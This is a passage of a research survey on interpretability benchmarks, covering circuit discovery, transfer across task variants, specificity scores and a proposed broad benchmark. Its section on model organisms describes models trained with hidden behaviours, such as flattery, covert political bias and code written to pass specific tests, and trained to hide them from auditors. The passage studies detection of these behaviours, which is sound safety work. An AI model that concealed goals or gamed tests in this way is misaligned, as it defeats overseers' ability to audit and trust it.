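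| Two networks have similar activations | They use them differently | Compare outputs, then make the same intervention in both |

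## Judging how far a result reaches beyond its task

Two tests can support the same result and still miss the same problem if both used the same few sentences. A circuit found on the sentence about Mary and John might fail when the names swap places. Its components might also be ones that the model needs for almost everything. The main benchmarks do little to check either possibility.

| Benchmark | Behaviours | Models | Output scored | Compares behaviours? |
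|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | More than 200 datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena | Any model with readable activations | A probe's label | No |
| SAEBench | Eight measures | Mainly Gemma-2-2B | Mostly labels and short answers | In three measures, as a check for side effects |
| AxBench | 500 concepts for each of four layers | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Whole replies | No |
| CausalGym | 29 linguistic contrasts | Nine sizes of model | Next word | No |
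| RAVEL | Attributes of entities, such as a city's country | Llama2-7B | Short answer | Only attributes of the same entity |
| MIB, circuits | Four tasks | GPT-2 small (117M) to Llama-3.1 8B | One token | No |
| InterpBench | One task for each of 86 networks | Very small transformers | The planted program's output | No |
| ReSi | Six tests on seven datasets | 14 architectures, with language models up to 1.7B | Activations and class predictions | No |

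The benchmarks that compare behaviours mostly compare closely related ones, such as naming a city's country and naming its language. None of these benchmarks measures whether a circuit for addition is also used for indirect object identification (IOI).

### From one wording to another

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still hold when a task's wording changes. They used IOI, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which the model reads which item is in each box and then has to name the item in a given box. They wrote 32 variants of these four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, an IOI sentence might have three people instead of two.

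For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then measured how much faithfulness is lost when the circuit from variant $i$ replaces variant $j$'s own circuit on $j$'s test prompts:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

A transfer counted as a failure if this loss was larger than the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

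| Task | Pairs of variants | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies three quarters of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Even a small loss can also count as a failure if it exceeds the noise. Some losses were large, though. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

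When transfer works in only one direction, the circuit for the harder variant may contain the circuit for the easier one. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Counting shared edges would not have identified the failures reliably. The median Jaccard similarity between two circuits' edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

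In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

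That conclusion doesn't follow from the number of templates alone, because many templates can share a circuit, as they did here. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for IOI. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for single prompts split cleanly by whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and finer differences between templates had no clear effect. The number of circuits per task may therefore be manageable, although an untested phrasing could still trigger another one.

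A variant can also test the proposed algorithm. In the published account of IOI, the model detects the repeated name and suppresses it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds sentences so that "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. The algorithm should then suppress "Mary" and answer "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the account is incomplete, even if the circuit was faithful on the original sentences.

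### One circuit from two mechanisms

Standard circuit discovery averages each edge's score over the whole dataset, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles the examples in different ways. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table gives faithfulness on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
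|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores on the two tasks could wrongly conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both. The same mistake is possible within a single task, where it is harder to notice because all the examples have the same label.

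### Circuits for different tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuit for IOI with its circuit for questions about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. The heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer did the same jobs in both. The heads that suppress the wrong name in IOI were also active in the colour task, but their signal was noisy and didn't help. When the researchers made those heads behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose sharply.

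That intervention is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78%, because two tasks can share components that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They took the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then set each circuit to zero and computed a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without another task's circuit.

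| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Overlap between tasks (Jaccard) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Single feed-forward neurons | 3.9% | Near zero for almost every pair | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable across prompts but not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits are more specific, but they vary so much between prompts that they hardly describe the task as a whole. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested.

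The gap of 0.7 points could understate the differences between circuits. If removing any of the six circuits took accuracy close to zero, the gap would be close to zero even for circuits with little in common. Li and Subramani partly address this by removing only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, this cut accuracy by 95% on addition itself and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, the removal hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

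These results can be consistent with the addition circuit's failure on entity binding, because a feed-forward block can be necessary for every task without being sufficient for any. Li and Subramani remove a circuit to test whether other tasks depend on its components, whereas Rai's team keep only the circuit to test whether its edges are sufficient.

Generic components may also make transfer between models look better than it is. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a map that carries circuits from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The transferred circuits were often as faithful as circuits found directly in the larger model. But a map trained on one task often worked for multiple-choice questions too, while some maps did only moderately well on the task they were trained on. This pattern would be expected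 if much of what transfers is components that many tasks share.

### Resampled data and changed settings

The circuit a search finds can change even when the task and wording stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran the search on each sample. They used IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard similarity between the circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

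The high figure for paraphrases may be compatible with the template results, despite the apparent contradiction. It describes circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. It also excludes subject-verb agreement, on which GPT-2's templates separated clearly, because the researchers didn't paraphrase those prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But a 3% change can still move an edge with a score near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

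A method's settings affect which circuit it finds at least as much as the data do. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers ran EAP-IG with two ways of combining scores and two kinds of patch. One circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, and they shared only three, a Jaccard similarity of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model's answers about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

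Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence about good circuits. On IOI, the circuits for this model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they weren't adequate explanations. A small difference also lowers Jaccard similarity more when the sets are small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score only 0.71, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

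Better estimates can remove some of the instability. Where EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average slope, CEAP, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each slope by the change in the activation over that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a^{k+1} - a^{k})$$

Suppose again that $m$ rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and that the activation passes through 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2 and 3. The slopes at the start of the five steps are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation, 3, by the average slope, 0.6, which gives 1.8. CEAP multiplies each step by its own slope and adds the results, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.2. This is closer to the true change in $m$, which is 1. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

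A change of method can alter a circuit more than a change of task. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. Its circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 with EAP-IG's circuits for the same task, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

### Why most circuits stop at one token

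All these studies score a single token. Rai and colleagues restrict addition to single-token numbers. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), which tests circuits from one task on another, scores only the first token the model generates.

When a task's answer is a single token, researchers can score it with a number that varies smoothly with every activation, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Attribution patching needs that smoothness to compute gradients. To write a longer text, a model repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again. Picking a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient. Once a patch has changed one word, the later words depend on that word as well as on the patch, so the original and patched runs can no longer be compared word by word.

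A researcher can avoid the jumps by scoring a fixed reply $y$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model can refuse a request in thousands of ways, so a component that makes one wording less likely may not stop the model from refusing. Researchers can instead sample whole replies and have a judge decide whether each is a refusal. If the model refuses half the time, 100 samples give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 samples. A search that needed 10,000 samples for every edge would be impractical.

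Refusal would also need pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ in little else, and a check that the model still answers the harmless ones. For sycophancy, researchers can still score a single answer by using questions with a known answer and adding a cue that favours a wrong one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) does this and subtracts a "bias" direction from the activations. On the same questions without the cue, accuracy after the subtraction was 94 to 98% across five model families, compared with 99% for a random direction. Testing without the cue is a useful check for side effects, but this scoring method doesn't extend to sycophancy such as praise for a bad essay, where there is no answer option to count.

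Planning is even harder to test, because the evidence comes before the planned event. To find out whether a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line, a researcher would have to replace the supposed plan at the start of the line, then check whether the model writes a different line that leads sensibly to the new rhyme, not just the same line with a new last word.

### The complaint from alignment research

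Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?*, argue that interpretability benchmarks mostly explain isolated or task-specific behaviours, and so can't show how a model trades off safety against human values or cultural norms. They cite one work for each of four kinds of benchmark, but the citations match those kinds poorly.

- **Neuron-level analysis.** Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, use the states of a model's neurons to score how similarly it represents the same meaning in different languages. This is an evaluation based on neurons, and it does concern one property.
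- **Attention-based probing.** Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel*, train a small probe on a frozen model's attention to decide which sentences of a long document to keep. It is a compression tool, not a benchmark. It isn't tied to one task either, since the same probe also worked on Chinese tasks without retraining.
- **Representation similarity.** Hrytsyna and Alves (2025) assess how well language models match patterns in human judgement, according to the title of *From Representation to Response*. That is a comparison with people, and not obviously one between networks.
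- **Causal intervention.** *Aligning as Debiasing*, by Xia and colleagues (2024), is by its title a method of training models through reinforcement learning with "interventional feedback". It changes a model's behaviour instead of testing an explanation of it.

Another benchmark cited alongside MIB, by Sacha and colleagues (2024), concerns "spatial misalignment". The "misalignment" in its title refers to where an explanation points, not to a model's values.

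The complaint still largely holds for MIB's circuit track, which scores each task separately. Li and Subramani's results support it much better than these citations do, by showing that a circuit can pass the usual tests on its own task without being specific to that task.

Naseem and colleagues' own benchmark, MisAlign-Profile, covers 112 domains: 14 for safety, 56 for values and 42 for culture. Its dataset pairs each of 382,424 prompts with an acceptable and an unacceptable response. A language model judges responses on safety, values and culture, and a response counts as aligned only if it passes all three. The same judge then scores the tested models' answers to the prompts.

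The headline result is "12%–34% misalignment trade-offs", but the paper gives no formula for a trade-off. The upper figure resembles the false failure rate of just over 34% that the paper reports for one group of prompts. Its main scores are also hard to interpret, because their formulas make sense for grading a judge but not for grading a model that writes new answers. Coverage, for example, is the share of items labelled misaligned on which the judge finds a violation in the tested model's own answer. Higher coverage is supposed to be better, but by this definition a model that never gave an unacceptable answer would score zero on both coverage and overall alignment.

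MisAlign-Profile also doesn't measure any internal mechanism. Its "mechanistic profiles" are plots of the output scores, grouped by whether a prompt involves mistakes about objects, attributes or relations. The paper lists the lack of direct probing of internal representations as a limitation. The benchmark could show that safety and cultural norms conflict in a model's answers, but not whether the two depend on the same components.

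### The case for narrow tasks

Breadth makes a benchmark harder to use for causal tests and harder to score. MisAlign-Profile, for example, includes the prompt "Should companies monitor employees' online activities?" No small change to this question reverses the right answer, so there is no clean counterfactual to patch from. People also disagree about which answers are acceptable, so a low score might reflect the judge's opinion. Even on the simpler job of sorting prompts into object, attribute and relation errors, the paper reports 88.2% accuracy for people and 83.6% for the model that labelled the dataset.

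In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, changing one name changes the correct answer, and anyone can check it. If a circuit fails on this task, the problem is therefore in the circuit or the method. Narrow tasks also let researchers build a known mechanism into a network, as InterpBench does, which nobody can yet do for cultural sensitivity.

Simple test items have counterfactuals and exact answers. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't justify testing each circuit on only one set. The 32 variants that Rai and colleagues wrote also have counterfactuals and exact answers, and they exposed failures that a single wording would have hidden.

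## Building a benchmark that covers many behaviours

A broad benchmark can keep the advantages of narrow tasks by combining many of them on one model. It also has to test each explanation on every behaviour, not only the one that explanation is meant to cover.

### A specification in nine steps

1. Choose the behaviours from a published taxonomy, so that nobody can pick only those that suit a method. Thirty behaviours might come from six groups of five: grammar, facts, arithmetic, tracking items through a text, following instructions, and safety-related behaviours such as refusal. Each behaviour then has close relatives, as addition has subtraction, and distant ones. Existing lists can help. Naseem and colleagues took their cultural domains from a UNESCO framework and their safety domains from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset.
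2. Confirm that the model shows each behaviour. MIB's threshold of 75% accuracy works for tasks with right answers. Refusal also needs a comparison, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones hardly distinguishes between them.
3. Write two counterfactuals for each prompt. For "13 plus 25", one changes a number and so changes the answer. The other swaps the two numbers, which leaves the answer at 38 and shows how much a patch disturbs the model when the answer should stay the same.
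4. Fix a shared set of components, such as every attention head and feed-forward block, and publish a rule for converting neurons or learned features into the same units. Without this, nobody can compare the circuits for two behaviours.
5. Run every method on every behaviour, with the same prompts and the same computing time. A method that skips the hard cases should not get an average over the easy ones.
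6. Score each intervention on its target and on all the other behaviours. With 30 behaviours, this gives each method a table of 30 rows and 30 columns.
7. Repeat everything with new random seeds, resampled prompts and paraphrases. The paraphrases should change the order of names and the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary, since circuits have failed to transfer across such changes.
8. Include random sets of components of the same size, and also a generic set, made up of the components with the largest average effect over all behaviours. If a circuit for addition does no better than the generic set, the method has probably found what the model needs for any task.
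9. Hold out whole behaviours as well as examples. With 20 public behaviours and 10 private ones, researchers can tune their methods on the first group, and the organisers can check whether the settings work on the second.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

The specification produces many measurements, and Barez and colleagues propose a way to organise them. Their framework has five dimensions, and most of its measures start from the effect of an intervention:

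$$s(S, x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h}))$$

Here $S$ is a set of components, $x$ is a prompt, and $M$ measures the behaviour, for instance as the difference between two logits. The second term is the same measurement after replacing the activations of $S$ with reference values $\tilde h$. Averaging over the prompts for a behaviour $B$ gives $s(S, B)$.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
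|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | The correlation, or the average gap, between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | The share of prompts on which intervening has more than a minimum effect |
| Stability | Does the result hold with another seed, setting or wording? | One minus the variance of the effect across paraphrases, divided by its mean square |
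| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three formulas below |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | The gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

The choice of measure matters within a dimension. Suppose three components have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, and a method estimates them as 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 2. Correlation is enough for ranking components, but predicting what an intervention will do also requires knowing the error.

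For causal validity, let $\bar S$ be all the components outside $S$. The three scores are

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h}))}{\mathbb{E}\,M(f(x))}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,M(f(x_{\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h}))}{\mathbb{E}\,M(f(x))}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S, B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S, B')|}$$

The sum in the last formula runs over the target behaviour and the control behaviours. If the model's preference for the right answer is normally 4 and drops to 1 without $S$, necessity is 0.75. If the preference is 3 with only $S$ left intact, sufficiency is also 0.75.

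MIB's faithfulness score subtracts what the model would score with every component patched, but necessity and sufficiency don't. On yes-or-no questions, a model that only guesses gets half right. So if $M$ is accuracy and the full model answers every question correctly, an empty circuit has a sufficiency of 0.5. A benchmark should subtract the guessing rate first or use a measure that is zero when the model has no preference.

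Barez and colleagues admit that their formulas aren't the only reasonable ones and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. They also note that measuring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, and that the tests with people are slow and subjective. A method's results can also depend on the task, so one that does well on recalling facts may do badly on reasoning. Testing a larger set of behaviours reduces this dependence, but the framework doesn't include such a set, and each researcher has to choose the control behaviours.

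### Why the control behaviours have to be fixed

That choice can halve a specificity score. Suppose that intervening on a component changes the target behaviour by 2.0 and three control behaviours by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its specificity is

$$\frac{2.0}{2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2} = 0.67$$

If two related behaviours are added and the same intervention has an effect of 1.5 on each, the denominator rises from 3 to 6 and specificity falls to 0.33, although the component is the same. A researcher who tests addition against grammar and geography will therefore report a more specific circuit than one who also tests subtraction and counting.

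The score for a completely unspecific component also depends on the number of behaviours. If an intervention affects all of them equally, specificity is 0.25 with four behaviours and 0.17 with six. Measurement noise lowers the score further because the formula adds absolute values. Suppose a researcher adds 20 unrelated controls on which the intervention has no true effect, and measures each with a standard error of 0.1. The average absolute effect measured on each control will be about 0.08 by chance. Together, the controls will add about 1.6 to the denominator and lower the original score from 0.67 to 0.43.

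A benchmark therefore has to fix and publish its control set, and should also publish the full table of effects. The *Mechanist* experiment on James's belief, by Wang and colleagues, provides a very small table of this kind. The effects below are drops in accuracy, and specificity is calculated with the question type that had the larger drop as the target.

| Heads switched off | Drop on questions about James's belief | Drop on questions about the fact | Specificity |
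|---|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The two specificity scores are similar, but the side effects go in opposite directions. The formula discards this difference because it takes absolute values. Averaging can also hide side effects. If an intervention raises the score by 2 on half of a control's prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero. The published table should therefore include the spread within each cell.

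Effects on different behaviours also need a common scale, since a change of 2 in a logit difference isn't comparable with a change of 0.2 in accuracy. One solution is to divide each effect by the effect that patching every component has on the same behaviour.

### Models with implanted behaviours

Few safety-related behaviours have clean counterfactuals and one-token answers. Researchers have instead trained such behaviours into models, which they call model organisms, and tested whether an investigator can find them. InterpBench plants a circuit in a model, while these benchmarks plant only a behaviour. They can show whether a tool helps someone discover the behaviour, but not whether the tool found the right components.

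The earliest tests were auditing games, in which teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later that year Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, another quietly favours Russia's interests, and another praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it. The team implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

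An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, with or without one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
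| A second model writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. The five tools that use activations, including SAEs, helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models given the stronger concealment training.

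Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers tuned the tools. They used 12 models, all with the milder concealment training, which covered only six of the 14 behaviours in the results. Their main example of success with SAEs involved one of those 12 models. The agent detected the model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. Separate averages for the other eight behaviours would show how much the tuning mattered, which is why the specification holds out whole behaviours.

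The agents also failed to use good evidence. In one case, a model secretly wrote code to pass specific tests, and an SAE found features in it for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak tool or a weak investigator, and a benchmark has to score the tool's raw output separately to distinguish the two.

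Ten guesses also give an agent several chances to be right by luck. Running the agent on the unmodified Llama would show how often common guesses, such as flattery, match a hidden behaviour by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that agents may find quirks Llama already had.

### Whether implanted behaviours resemble learned ones

Training on a narrow set of examples may make a behaviour unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and that amplifying the average difference was often enough to expose the implanted behaviour.

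Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They implanted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models of about one billion parameters. They used seven training methods for each and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. One tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations as LatentQA does. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average.

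Success averaged only 10.8% on models trained with the most realistic of the seven methods, which built the quirk into data that the model's developers had used for one stage of its original training. It was also low, at 16.3%, on models of a different design that had learned the quirk by imitating the trained models' replies. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk the team retrained this way, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

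Adding unrelated data, a common way to make training less narrow, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark builders to use several training methods and to match how often the behaviour appears. AuditBench varies the training method but doesn't match the frequency, so some of the differences in its results may reflect how strongly a model shows the behaviour.

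Implanting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compare models with implanted behaviours to the originals on general knowledge, chat quality, and whether a judge can tell their written reasoning apart. All 11 earlier projects they list measured the target behaviour, but only four fully reported a knowledge test and none fully reported chat quality. This tally is slightly unfair to AuditBench, which also checks how well its models follow instructions.

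They retrained 80 models from *Pando*, which use hidden rules to answer questions such as whether to buy a car. The released versions had 85.7% of the original model's chat quality and 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining on pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of the loss. It also changed the results for one of the nine tools they tested, the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to earlier activations to see which words they make more likely. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

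Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training usually made quirks harder to find. The two papers concern different faults, so their results need not conflict. Narrow training can leave traces that make a behaviour too easy to find, while damage to the model can make it too hard to find. A benchmark that uses implanted behaviours may therefore overrate or underrate a tool, and builders have to check for both faults.

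One remedy for damage also helps with matching. Wang, Bau and Wallace average the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Lowering $q$ moves the model back towards the original and weakens the implanted behaviour. A builder could choose $q$ separately for each model so that they all show the behaviour in, say, 70% of cases.

The same team also trained models with biases that a medical model might pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Each bias has one set of cases with the triggering detail and a matched set without it, and the answers are multiple choice, so these behaviours suit the causal tests in the specification.

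Neither paper makes the most important comparison, between an implanted behaviour and a naturally learned one. Sycophancy would be a good behaviour to test, because ordinary training often produces it. Researchers could implant stronger sycophancy in a model that shows little of it, so that it appears as often as in a naturally sycophantic model, and then check whether the same tools do best on both models.

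### Benchmarks for interpretability agents

AuditBench uses an agent to test tools, while other 2026 benchmarks test the agents themselves. Such agents would be useful for a broad benchmark because people can't write explanations for hundreds of combinations of method and behaviour.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job adverts. For each one, an agent had to find the best of 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It could write texts and see which features they activated, then had to submit one feature. The benchmark compares this with a feature that experts chose and gives three scores. The first compares the features' average ranks by activation strength on texts with the concept:

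$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

The second measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including near misses such as an English text about Portuguese. The third measures how much more the model expresses the concept when the researchers amplify the feature than it does with no intervention or with a random direction of the same size, whichever baseline scores higher.

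| | Rank | Separation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3, the best agent overall | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Best agent on each score | 75.4 | 92.9 | 31.5 | |

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are much weaker at finding features that steer the model. But the agents could only measure activations while searching, and features that detect a concept often differ from those that produce it. Some of the experts' features also came from public lists of features for steering. The gap therefore partly reflects what the agents could observe, and a fairer test would give them a steering tool.

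The rank score is fragile too, because a feature that doesn't fire on a text gets the worst possible rank, 131,072. Suppose there are 20 texts and the experts' feature has an average rank of 10. If the agent's feature ranks 10th on 19 texts but doesn't fire on the last, its average rank is about 6,560, and its score falls from 100 to 0.3. Using the median rank would avoid this.

Other benchmarks test whether agents can repeat published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component, and its answers often agreed with the published ones. A language model that saw a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well, so this test can't show that choosing its own experiments helped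 the agent.

The published answers may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 new texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly reported this would have lost marks. The model behind the agent also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess the answers to others from superficial clues.

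Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model. The test can check whether an agent grouped the components sensibly, but the agent could still give two interchangeable components the same wrong description.

Memorisation is also a risk in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), whose replication tasks use ten well-known circuits and state the hypothesis in the instructions. It adds open-ended questions that nobody has specifically studied, so agents cannot have memorised the answers, but graders have no known answers to check against. Similarly, Wang and colleagues tested *Mechanist*'s experimental skill by having it reproduce 16 papers, but judged its new hypotheses on novelty, impact and testability, none of which requires a hypothesis to be true. Private behaviours are a better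 test for a broad benchmark, because the organisers can check an agent's explanation against new interventions.

### The number of runs

Suppose the benchmark has 30 behaviours and one model with 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, so the model has 1,056 components. Each behaviour has 200 test prompts, each written in five wordings, which gives 1,000 prompts per behaviour. Eight methods, including the baselines, each find one circuit per behaviour for each of five random seeds, which gives 1,200 circuits.

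| Test | Calculation | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each circuit and test every behaviour | 1,200 × 30 × 1,000 | 36 million |
| Keep only the circuit and test its target | 1,200 × 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| Patch every component separately | 1,056 × 30 × 1,000 | 32 million |
| Patch every connection separately | about 541,000 × 30 × 1,000 | 16 billion |

If one processor handles 500 short prompts a second, the first three tests take about 38 hours. Testing every circuit on all 30 behaviours takes 30 times as long as testing it only on its target, but is still practical. Measuring circuits at five sizes would multiply the figures in the first two rows by five, and each extra model would require running all the tests again.

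Long replies are more expensive. If ten of the behaviours need them, a judge model has to read 12 million replies in the first test, which costs $12,000 at a tenth of a cent per reply. Investigations by agents are expensive too. Testing AuditBench's 56 models with 13 tool settings and 16 repeats takes 11,648 investigations. If the investigator writes 25,000 tokens in each, the total is about 290 million tokens.

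Tests with people would be the slowest part. If a good explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting the model from 60% to 70%, detecting the improvement with 80% probability takes about 350 judgments with the explanation and 350 without. For each behaviour, the eight methods can share the judgments made without an explanation, so 240 explanations need about 95,000 judgments. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 800 hours. A benchmark would probably have to test people on a sample of the explanations and use a language model for the rest, after checking that the two agree on the sample.

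The search for circuits also has to rely on approximation. Patching every connection would take one processor more than a year, so most methods will estimate the effects from gradients. Organisers can measure the resulting error by patching 1% of the connections exactly, using 100 prompts per behaviour, which takes about 16 million runs, or nine hours. Half of the sample should come from connections near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. Most connections have almost no effect, so on a purely random sample even a method that estimated zero for everything would appear accurate.
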